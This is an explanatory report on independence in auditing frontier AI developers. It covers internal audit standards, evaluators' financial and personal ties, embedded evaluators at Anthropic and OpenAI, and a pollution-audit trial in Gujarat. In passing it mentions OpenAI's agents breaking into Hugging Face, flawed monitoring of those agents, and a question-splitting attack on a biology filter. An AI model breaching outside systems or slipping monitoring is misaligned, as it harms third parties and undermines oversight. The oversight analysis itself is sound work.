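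Under the IIA's rules, auditors must not assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible, and their objectivity is presumed to be impaired if they held that responsibility within the past 12 months. After that the presumption ends, but the auditor and her supervisor should still consider whether her earlier role affects her objectivity. The rule covers specific activities, not whole teams, so it allows an auditor who left the safety team last month to check that team's work if she had no part in it.

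The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) requires a qualified, independent assessor to review a company's internal audit function, or validate the function's self-assessment, at least every five years. At least one member of the assessment team must be a Certified Internal Auditor, a qualification that shows knowledge of auditing but not of AI. Staff from another department of the company do not count as independent. Neither do two organisations that review each other, although a rotation among three or more may. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. If they had also reviewed each other's internal audit functions, the IIA would not have accepted the reviews as independent.

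With five years between reviews, an internal audit function set up today could miss problems in its first few generations of models before anyone checked whether it was any good. The IIA suggests that boards consider more frequent reviews after changes of leadership or heavy staff turnover, and a frontier developer could reasonably choose to have one every year or two.

### The case for internal audit in AI companies

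Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, made the fullest argument for applying this model to AI in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He starts from the premise that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to assess, and that developers did not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. A board that hears about these problems only from managers is poorly placed to notice when the managers are wrong.

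Schuett thinks an internal audit function could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer who believes her manager ignored a bad test result may not want to tell that manager's boss, and may be even less willing to call a journalist.

He also concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it and that it is limited by its auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. His case relies largely on experience in other industries. A bank's auditors can check a loan against well-understood rules, while an AI developer's auditors may have to decide whether a recently invented test measures anything. His case is therefore stronger when auditors check whether a developer followed its own procedures than when they check whether those procedures are adequate.

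Raji, Smart and colleagues had already proposed a procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). It has five stages, and auditors are meant to go through them before the company launches a system. Applied to the biology filter, they would look roughly like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the filter is for, which of the company's principles apply and who could be hurt if it fails.
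2. **Mapping.** They find out who built, tested and approved it, and interview those people.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They gather the design documents, the data descriptions and the test records. If nobody wrote down why the team chose those 500 questions, that is already a finding.
4. **Testing.** They try to break the filter themselves, and here they might discover the splitting attack.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with what the company expected, rank the remaining risks, agree on repairs and write the report.

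The testing stage goes further than many audits of management systems, which would examine only the records. It also requires more skill, because an auditor who can't think like an attacker will run a second weak test that lends undeserved support to the first. Raji and colleagues used the example of a system that detects smiles in photographs, where the main concern was that it would perform worse for some groups of people. Their procedure specifies when to test but not how to measure whether a model helps somebody make a weapon.

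### Whether insiders can be independent enough

Internal auditors remain employees. The company pays them, can promote or dismiss them, and can usually keep their reports secret. The IIA would have them depend on the board rather than on managers, which helps only if the board has different aims from the managers. The IIA's 2024 paper notes that a chief executive may sit on the board and even chair it. If the directors are counting on a profitable launch, the auditors will still be reporting to people who want the same thing as the managers.

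Raji and colleagues accepted that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Defenders of internal auditing usually reply that these auditors see more, and see it earlier. They can read the records of abandoned tests and question the engineer who wrote a safeguard while it is still easy to change. Outsiders often arrive when the model is nearly finished. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November 2026, even they could not read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted by Boise State Public Radio.

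This reply is right about finding problems, but outsiders can't tell whether internal auditors were frank in a report that only the board reads. Outside auditors who rely on internal results therefore need to know how the company protected the people who produced them.

Auditors tend to worry less about closeness. In a survey reported by the IIA (2026), 80% of audit and risk professionals said that none of the responsibilities shared between the second and third lines threatened internal audit's independence. The IIA takes this as support for cooperation between the two lines. But the respondents were judging arrangements within their own profession, and a developer whose two lines depend on the same few biologists is an unusual case.

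### What the developers have

Frontier developers have built their own safety governance, mostly committees and officers who help make decisions. The table is based on the developers' published frameworks and dates each version because developers revise them often.

| Developer and document | Who reviews or decides | What the board can do, or where concerns go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A Safety Advisory Group of staff advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions; employees can report suspected breaches under a company policy |
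| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Staff can report breaches anonymously to the officer; reports about the officer can go to the board |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, review plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities | The framework sets out no separate audit function |

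None of these bodies is an internal audit function in the IIA's sense. A group that advises on whether to release a model can't later give an independent opinion on whether the release was sound. Under Anthropic's 2024 arrangement, one officer helped decide whether the company had met its safety commitments and also received complaints that it had broken them. Sending complaints about the officer to the board addresses personal misconduct, but doesn't clearly address a complaint about an engineer's test that the officer had accepted in good faith.

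The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports a spokesperson's explanation that this balances continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation may also keep a chair from growing too comfortable with the teams whose work the group reviews. But it does not make the chair an auditor, and an employee who expects to return to one of those teams next year has a reason to go easy on it.

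In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had not disbanded the team and that its leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

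Deeper integration can make models safer, since a biologist who works beside the engineers can object to a design before they build it. It also moves second-line staff closer to the first line, which gives the company a greater need for a separate third line. The reports show that OpenAI's risk leads are part of management, so their approval cannot replace an audit. The reports do not settle whether OpenAI weakened its safety work.

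Some developers also have teams whose job is to challenge their colleagues. In 2025, when Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the assessment alongside METR. Such a team can have more technical skill than any conventional internal auditor. To count as a third line, it would also need to report to the board, have a budget that the research managers could not cut, and take no part in the work it reviewed.

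### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Both men said OpenAI linked their dismissal to these outside contacts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by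 The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its research leaders wrote that the employees' public letter did not fully describe a "significant breach of trust", and they denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. Financial Express reproduced their note in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. METR declined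 to comment.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. OpenAI did not disclose what information it meant, and it may have had legal reasons not to. The employees and the company each have an interest in their own version. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the blogger thezvi, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this is evidence of OpenAI's reputation rather than of what happened.

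Whichever account is true, the case matters for the design of internal audits. The three were safety staff, so they belonged mainly to the second line, and the IIA's protection against removal covers only the head of internal audit. Their letter, addressed to OpenAI's board members and safety committees among others, asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If staff don't know what they may share, cautious employees will tell evaluators too little, and careless ones may reveal something that should stay secret.

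A board could reduce both risks before an evaluator arrives. It could approve written rules on what the contact person may share, name someone who can decide unclear cases the same day, and require a board committee to review any plan to dismiss the contact person during the audit or soon after it. The company must still be able to fire someone who leaks secrets, but the committee would see the evidence and the employee would get the reasons in writing.

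OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside assessors. When OpenAI announced the assessors in November, Apollo Research's terms required them to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who approached them without its prior approval. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more people. Requiring the company's involvement protects secrets and makes the limits clearer, but an employee with a complaint about her managers may decide it is safer not to approach an assessor.

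### Eight auditors and one biology filter

Suppose the developer with the biology filter sets up an internal audit function with eight auditors. Five of them moved over from the safety team within the past year because few other people understood the technology. The company plans to release its next model in six weeks. Before then, the board wants to know whether the safety team followed the company's testing procedure and whether the test was good enough to show that the filter works.

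The head of internal audit asks each auditor what work they did on the filter and whether they have any other ties to it.

| Auditor | Tie to the filter | May this auditor serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter designer | Left the safety team 4 months ago | No |
| Test writer | Wrote the 500 questions; left 7 months ago | No |
| Release adviser | Recommended using the filter; left 10 months ago | No |
| Code reviewer | Checked part of the filter's code, then left 11 months ago | Only on other parts, after disclosure |
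| Hacking tester | Left 5 months ago; never worked on the filter | Yes, after disclosure |
| Former bank auditor, now head of internal audit | None | Yes |
| IT auditor | None | Yes |
| Lawyer | Married to the engineer who now maintains the filter | No |

If the company had barred everyone who came from the safety team, it would have lost the hacking tester, who knows how to attack a safeguard, and kept the lawyer, who has the closest personal tie. The hacking tester may still be inclined to trust her former colleagues, which the IIA calls familiarity bias. That is a good reason for someone else to review her conclusions.

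Three auditors can therefore take part without restrictions. They can answer the board's first question by comparing test dates, model versions and approvals with the procedure. The second question depends on whether the 500 questions resemble what a capable attacker would ask, and none of the three is a biologist. The IIA says that auditors must take on only work for which they have or can acquire the competence, and these auditors cannot acquire a biologist's competence in six weeks.

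The IIA suggests several ways to manage an impairment, and the head of internal audit takes them to the board.

*Reassigning* people has already produced the team of three. *Rescheduling* would help little because the presumption against the release adviser ends in two months, against the test writer in five and against the filter designer in eight, all after the launch. Even after a year, the head would still have to ask whether a designer can judge her own design with an open mind.

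Narrowing the scope would let the three auditors finish the procedural check on time. This is honest as long as the report states plainly that nobody assessed the test's quality.

The company could fill the gap by *outsourcing*. It could hire a biosecurity specialist who did not work on the filter to write new questions and judge the results, under the supervision of the head of internal audit. This would still be a first-party audit. The filter designer and the test writer can explain their choices in interviews, but they should not choose the new questions or write the findings.

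The head must tell the board what the shortage means for the audit, and the board should work with managers to fix it. The board can approve money for the specialist now and for a permanent biologist later, preferably recruited from outside the safety team. It can also ask managers to space out future transfers from that team, so that a group of auditors doesn't become unavailable for the same work at once.

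ISO's exception for internal auditors who cannot be independent would hardly apply, since the company can hire a specialist to do the work that its own three auditors cannot. If the specialist needs eight weeks, the board can delay the launch by two weeks or release the model on time. If it releases on time, the minutes should record that the directors knew nobody independent had yet checked whether the filter works.

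## Checking an outside auditor's ties to the developer

The biosecurity specialist whom the board might hire could have reasons to go easy on the developer even though she did not build the filter. She may own shares in it, hope to work there next year or be married to its head of research. Anyone who relies on an outside auditor needs to find such ties, decide which matter and see what the auditor has done about them.

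### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

Accountants have debated auditors' independence for much longer than AI evaluators have. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics sorts threats to independence into five types. An accountant who finds a serious threat must remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level with a safeguard, or decline the work. The table gives an example from AI auditing and a suitable safeguard for each type.

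| Threat | What goes wrong | Example from AI | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | The evaluator owns shares in the developer or gets most of its income from it | Sell the shares; limit the income from any one client; never tie pay to the findings |
| Self-review | The auditor judges its own earlier work | The firm helped to write the tests it now audits | Refuse to audit anything the firm designed or advised on |
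| Advocacy | The auditor has been promoting the client | The firm recommends the developer's model to its own customers | Give up one of the two roles |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | The lead evaluator shares a house with one of the developer's engineers | Take that person off the audit; change the lead every few years |
| Intimidation | Pressure, real or feared, keeps the auditor from speaking freely | The developer hints that it may not share its next model | A contract that the developer can't end because of a finding, and a direct line to its board |

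One tie can create several threats to an auditor's independence. If an evaluator's largest client also supplies the unreleased models it studies, the evaluator stands to lose both money and access, and a limit on fees addresses only the money.

The accountants' code also includes a test of whether a reasonable and informed outsider would accept the auditor's conclusion about its own independence. METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a similar test. Staff write down their conflicts and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes this passage to argue that METR and similar groups fail the test. The test is good, but an auditor may be lenient when applying it to itself, and outsiders can repeat it only if the auditor publishes the details of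 its conflicts.

### Seven ties, in order

Suppose the developer with the biology filter now wants an outside audit that customers and the public can rely on, and a firm of forty people offers to do it. It makes sense to start with the ties that leave records and could rule the firm out, and to end with those that only the firm's staff can reveal.

The first thing to check is who owns the audit firm. If the developer owns it or appoints people to its board, no safeguard will help, and the developer should hire a different auditor. With a non-profit, which has no owners, the first thing to check is who chooses its directors.

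Shares in the developer matter whether the audit firm or a member of its team owns them. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit and to disclose indirect holdings, such as a fund that owns some of its shares. They would let other team members hold equity if they disclose it, because so many experts in the field own some that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets a stricter rule, which keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

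The third tie is the fee. Pay that rises with a favorable result gives the auditor an obvious incentive to report one, and Apollo refuses such pay. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a fixed fee does not remove the incentive if the auditor believes a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

The next step is to find out what else the firm sells to the developer, buys from it or sells together with it. The search should cover the firm's whole corporate group, since the evaluation staff may know little about a sales agreement that their parent company signed.

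Free services from a developer are easy to overlook because there is no invoice. An evaluator may get model access, computing power, office space or travel. Some of this is necessary for the work, and some covers expenses the evaluator would otherwise have to pay itself.

Past and future jobs can both tie an auditor to the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor or back. Where a long period would exclude too many people, they suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. Because the lead auditor could then become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work, they also suggest making the lead sign the findings. Future jobs are harder to police, since a young evaluator may think of the developer as her next employer without having spoken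 to anyone there. The audit firm can at least require her to report any job offer and leave the audit while she considers it.

Personal relationships come last because there is no public register of friendships. The firm has to ask its staff about partners, relatives, housemates and close friends at the developer, and trust the answers. A firm that reports no ties has probably asked the wrong questions, because the field is so small that almost everyone will have something to declare.

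Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They also propose stricter requirements the more confidence an audit is meant to provide. The lowest of their four levels requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. The second adds cooling-off periods, a spread of clients and published terms of engagement. The third requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

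### When the auditor has also been an adviser

Certification bodies have the most detailed rules on what other work they may do. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars them from offering or providing management system consultancy, which means helping to set up, implement or maintain a management system. The ban covers every part of the same legal entity and any organisation under the certifier's control, so a certifier can't avoid it by opening a consulting department. Certifiers may still teach general courses on the standard, as long as the trainer gives no company-specific advice.

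An individual auditor's past work can also create a conflict of interest. Someone who advised a client on its management system should normally not take part in certifying that client for at least two years after the advice ended. A two-year wait is also the usual remedy when the certifier has ties to a separate consulting firm that advised the client. The internal auditors' standards presume a conflict for only 12 months, so a person could audit her old work as an internal auditor a year before a certifier could normally assign her to audit it.

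Certifiers must also look continually for new risks to their impartiality, including those from ownership, staff, shared resources, contracts and marketing. ISO/IEC acknowledge that certifiers are paid by the companies they certify and that this is a potential threat. They list four of the accountants' five threats and leave out advocacy, although they forbid certifiers to suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

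Most AI evaluators are not certification bodies, so these ISO/IEC rules do not bind them. Suppose two members of the forty-person firm spent last spring helping the developer write its testing procedure. The firm could audit that procedure in the autumn without breaking the rules, but it would be judging its own advice. Keeping the two advisers off the audit team would help a little, but if the procedure was inadequate, their colleagues would still have to tell the client that the firm had sold it inadequate advice.

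Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting in AI as well. This boundary is awkward to draw because an evaluator that finds a way around a developer's biology filter will have ideas about how to fix it. Under ISO/IEC rules, certification auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. An AI evaluator could do the same by describing the attack in full and leaving the repair to the developer. That is slower, and when the danger is a pathogen, some developers would reasonably prefer to get the evaluator's help now and find a different auditor next year.

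### How much income from one client is too much

An auditor's financial dependence on a client is usually measured by the client's share of the auditor's annual income. Brundage and colleagues call this share "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence, and they report that other fields typically set the benchmark at 10% or 15% of annual fees.

Exceeding these benchmarks does not always disqualify an auditor. Under the accountants' code, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from a listed company for two years running must have an outside accountant review the audit. It has to give up the client only if this continues for five years.

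Suppose the forty-person firm has an annual income of $12 million, of which the developer pays $1.5 million. The developer's share is 12.5%, which is between the two benchmarks. But the developer also lets the firm use its models for free, and the firm would otherwise have paid $1 million for this. If that counts as income, it has to be added to both figures. The developer then provides $2.5 million out of $13 million, or about 19%, which exceeds both benchmarks.

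It is debatable whether free use of the model should count toward the developer's share. The firm has to run the model to test it, and access for that purpose is not a gift. But if the firm also uses the model to write its software and do research for other clients, the developer is paying some of its running costs. A fair method would count only the use outside testing. In the example, about $350,000 of such use is enough to push the developer's share past 15%. The firm should also state the price it used to value this use, since the developer's list price may be far above what the computing costs.

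There are so few frontier developers that the benchmarks are hard to meet. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that six companies signed the voluntary safety accord the White House announced in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. A firm that audited all six, did no other work and earned the same from each would get 16.7% of its income from each client. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and ten to get down to 10%. In practice it would probably struggle to sign up even three, partly because developers may worry about their secrets reaching rivals through a shared auditor.

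High fees are a further problem for small firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at the second of their four levels might cost $1 million or more. A firm would need $10 million of income to keep a $1 million contract at 10%. They suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, without saying how high, and that a firm could more easily stay below it by working for other AI companies or doing things besides auditing. But the firms that can most easily keep each client below 10% are large consultancies, which tend to have other business with the developers. The alternative is for someone other than the developer to pay.

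### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

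Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said the work was important and urgent enough to justify this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a part of Accenture that would build services around Anthropic's Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment so far. The partners also planned to sell joint products to large companies and to invest together in a centre for designing new ones.

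Accenture easily passes the fee test. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller and could depend heavily on the same money, so the result depends on which of the two is measured. The percentage also excludes what Accenture earns by helping other companies use Claude. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe for banks, Accenture's consultants would have to explain this to the banks they had sold it to. That is a self-interest threat, and the joint sales effort adds an advocacy threat. A self-review threat would arise if the evaluators examined safeguards that their own colleagues had set up for customers.

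There is still a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. It knows how businesses use these models, which a small research group may not. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, and its reputation would suffer if it approved a model that then did serious harm. The arrangement is also not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will use other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers.

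There is no public account of how Accenture keeps the two businesses apart. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Normal safeguards would include separate managers, pay that does not depend on sales of Claude, and a rule against sharing findings with the sales side. Accenture may have these, but outsiders can't assume it does, because it has not described any.

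Replacing Accenture with one of the big accounting firms might not help. PwC plans to train and certify 30,000 of its professionals on Claude and has set up a joint centre with Anthropic. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 people and is building AI products with Anthropic. Both firms have decades of experience in managing conflicts of interest, but they would have one to manage if they audited Anthropic.

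### METR's ties and funding

METR, by contrast, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR, its money comes from donors such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and TED's Audacious Project, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months (Infobae, *Quién está detrás de METR*, 2026).

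Anthropic does not pay METR for its work, but it now gives a METR team access like that of employees. Anthropic announced this access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

METR discloses three kinds of ties to AI companies that do not involve fees. The first is what METR describes as significant free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship with AI companies". The second is that METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre where some AI company employees have desks. The third is that some people directly involved in one assessment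 had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

Past jobs also connect auditors to developers. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, which a former OpenAI researcher led, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Infobae reports that other staff have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that if METR had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be, it would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has. Bak-Coleman is more concerned with the whole field. He writes that many evaluators get their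 money from charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk, and that some of the billionaires behind those charities invested in AI companies. He asks how people would react if oil companies had such links to the groups that inspected them.

A third critic, Kevin Bass, claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported this claim without checking it. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares did not go to his organisation.

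METR responds to such criticism by saying that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP. It also says it chooses its own research methods, reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Much of what its critics know about its friendships and offices comes from those disclosures, so an evaluator with the same ties that didn't disclose them would look more independent.

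Some of the charges are stronger than others. Bass's argument depends on several connections, and the last is the least certain because METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it refers to "many others" and gives no amounts. Even if the money does flow that way, a foundation that exists partly to reduce AI risk might welcome a harsh report even if it lowered the value of the foundation's shares. METR could settle much of this by publishing how much each large donor gives.

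The charge about personal ties is harder to answer, because METR itself supplies the evidence. Disclosing a tie lets readers discount an assessment, but it does not make an evaluator whose housemate works for the developer more objective. METR says that it weighs the skills it needs against potential bias, which means that it sometimes keeps an expert with a conflict of interest on the job. Working in Anthropic's offices every day will probably strengthen personal ties, as it would for any embedded evaluator. In the summer of 2026, however, METR helped to find flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, so its ties have not stopped it from criticising a developer that had employed some METR staff.

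### Both cases against the open letter

On the day that Anthropic named Accenture, a coalition of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five conditions:

1. Embedded evaluators should be meaningfully independent, have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
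2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the developer's board and publish their findings, subject only to limited redactions.
4. The developer should not be able to punish them for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or through the loss of their funding.
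5. They should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories call the list incomplete and point to AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms for evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. The table compares both arrangements with the conditions about the evaluator's ties and freedom to report.

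| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No developer owns or governs it | Met | Met |
| No other significant commercial business | Not met, because of the joint business group | Met, unless free model use counts as business |
| No pay that depends on the findings | Anthropic pays, but nothing suggests that the findings affect the fee | Met; Anthropic pays nothing |
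| Full editorial control | Not shown | Mostly met: Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Conflicts disclosed and reduced | Not in the announcements | Disclosed; critics doubt that METR reduces them enough |
| Funding survives a harsh report | Doubtful while Anthropic pays | Met for money, but not clearly for access or free model use |

Reuters reports that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic said its other evaluator partnerships were at an early stage and gave evaluators more limited access and publication rights. It is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, which moves it toward meeting the letter's call for several evaluators.

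METR has close to full access, but its access matches the letter's exact terms less closely. Its staff can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Customer data is the only one of these that the letter's exception clearly covers.

Accenture therefore fails one of the letter's explicit minimums, while METR fails none outright. This is partly because the letter specifically bans ownership, other business and conditional pay, which are ties a large company is likely to have. Friendships, shared offices, past jobs and free model use are more likely at a non-profit evaluator, and the letter covers them only under a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would compete with firms like Accenture for this work, and one is on METR's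 policy staff. Their interest does not make the ban on other business a bad rule, since certification bodies have worked under a similar one for years. But a reader who applied the accountants' five threats instead of the letter would ask both organisations for more than they have published. Accenture would need to explain how it separates its evaluators from its Claude business, and METR would need to disclose which of the people assessing Anthropic have close friends or partners there and what work those assessors did.

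## Choosing and paying the auditor

An audit firm can pass every check on its ties to a developer and still depend on that developer for next year's work. Say the developer with the biology filter hires a firm that owns none of its shares, has no other business with it and employs no spouse or housemate of its staff. The fee is a fixed $1.5 million, due whatever the firm finds. The developer can't pay more for a more favorable report, but it can hire a different firm next year.

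### Why a flat fee still leaves pressure

If the firm expects a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a mild report and a 50% chance after a harsh one, the harsh report reduces its expected income by 40% of $1.5 million, or $600,000. The loss is larger if the firm hopes for several more years of work, or if other developers might hear that it is difficult. This gives the firm a reason to be mild even if nobody at the developer threatens it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of auditing's problems to auditors being "hired, paid, and even fired" by the organisations they audit.

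The developer can also get a lenient audit from an evaluator who feels no pressure. Three honest evaluators might test whether a model can solve laboratory problems, with one allowing a single attempt at each problem, another ten and the third a hundred. All three could defend their methods. If the developer hires the evaluator who allows one attempt, the model will probably get the lowest score without anyone distorting the results.

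Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also devote an appendix to the risks of "auditee pays" models and to the alternatives, which they think the field should explore urgently. The field has few examples of these alternatives to learn from. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. So they created an alternative in India, and their experiment is the strongest evidence on such arrangements.

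### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the strict written rules, audit teams had to meet technical standards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

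Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under the rule. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

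- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

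Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

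Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the reform. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at those plants still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

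About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste, at plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the entire legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

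The researchers introduced the four parts together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors could still have won work by being known as lenient, whatever the fee. If nobody had repeated the measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random.

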